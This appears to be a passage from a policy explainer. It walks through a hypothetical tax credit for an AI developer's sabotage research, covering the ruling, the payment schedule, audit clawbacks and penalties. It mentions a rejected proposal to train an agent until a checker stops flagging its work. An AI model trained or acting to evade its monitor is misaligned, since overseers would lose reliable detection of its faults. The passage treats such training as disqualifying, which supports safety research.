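The decision takes 77 days. It limits the expenditure that can qualify to the extra cost of the sabotage research, but doesn't set a dollar amount. If the IRS accepts the original budget, that cost is $900,000 and the credit is $225,000. The developer receives $135,000 when it files its return and the other $90,000 when it publishes the results.

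In July the product team proposes training the agent until the checker stops flagging its work. This would change the project, so the developer has to ask for a new ruling. Assuming the entry for this kind of research bans training against a monitor, as the draft entry for interpretability does, the specialist refuses. Going ahead would cost the developer the whole $225,000, so it drops the idea.

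When the project ends, the office compares the results with the plan and confirms that the team ran the promised experiments. Two years later, the IRS audits the costs and finds from time records that $100,000 of the claimed wages paid for finding ordinary mistakes. The developer repays $25,000, plus a $5,000 penalty if it was careless. It can challenge that calculation, but neither side can reopen the question of whether the sabotage experiments were safety research.
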